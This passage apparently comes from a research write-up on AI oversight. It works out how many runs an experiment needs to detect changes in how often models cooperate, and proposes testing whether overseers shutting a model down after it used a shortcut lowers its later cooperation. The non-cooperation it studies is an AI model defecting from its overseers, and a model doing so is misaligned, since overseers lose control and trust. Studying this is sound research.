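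The experiment would also need many more runs than Pollanen's. Suppose models cooperate in 80 per cent of runs at some level of capability on the way up and in 60 per cent on the way down. The experimenter would need about 80 separate runs in each direction to have a four-in-five chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Several answers from one run would not count as separate runs, because they share the same history.

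Cooperation could also fail to return because people trust the model less. An experiment could test this by having the overseer shut the model down more readily after it had used the shortcut in one group of runs, and keep the same policy throughout in another. If only the first group had a lower return threshold, the operators could restore cooperation by changing how they treated the model, without making it weaker.
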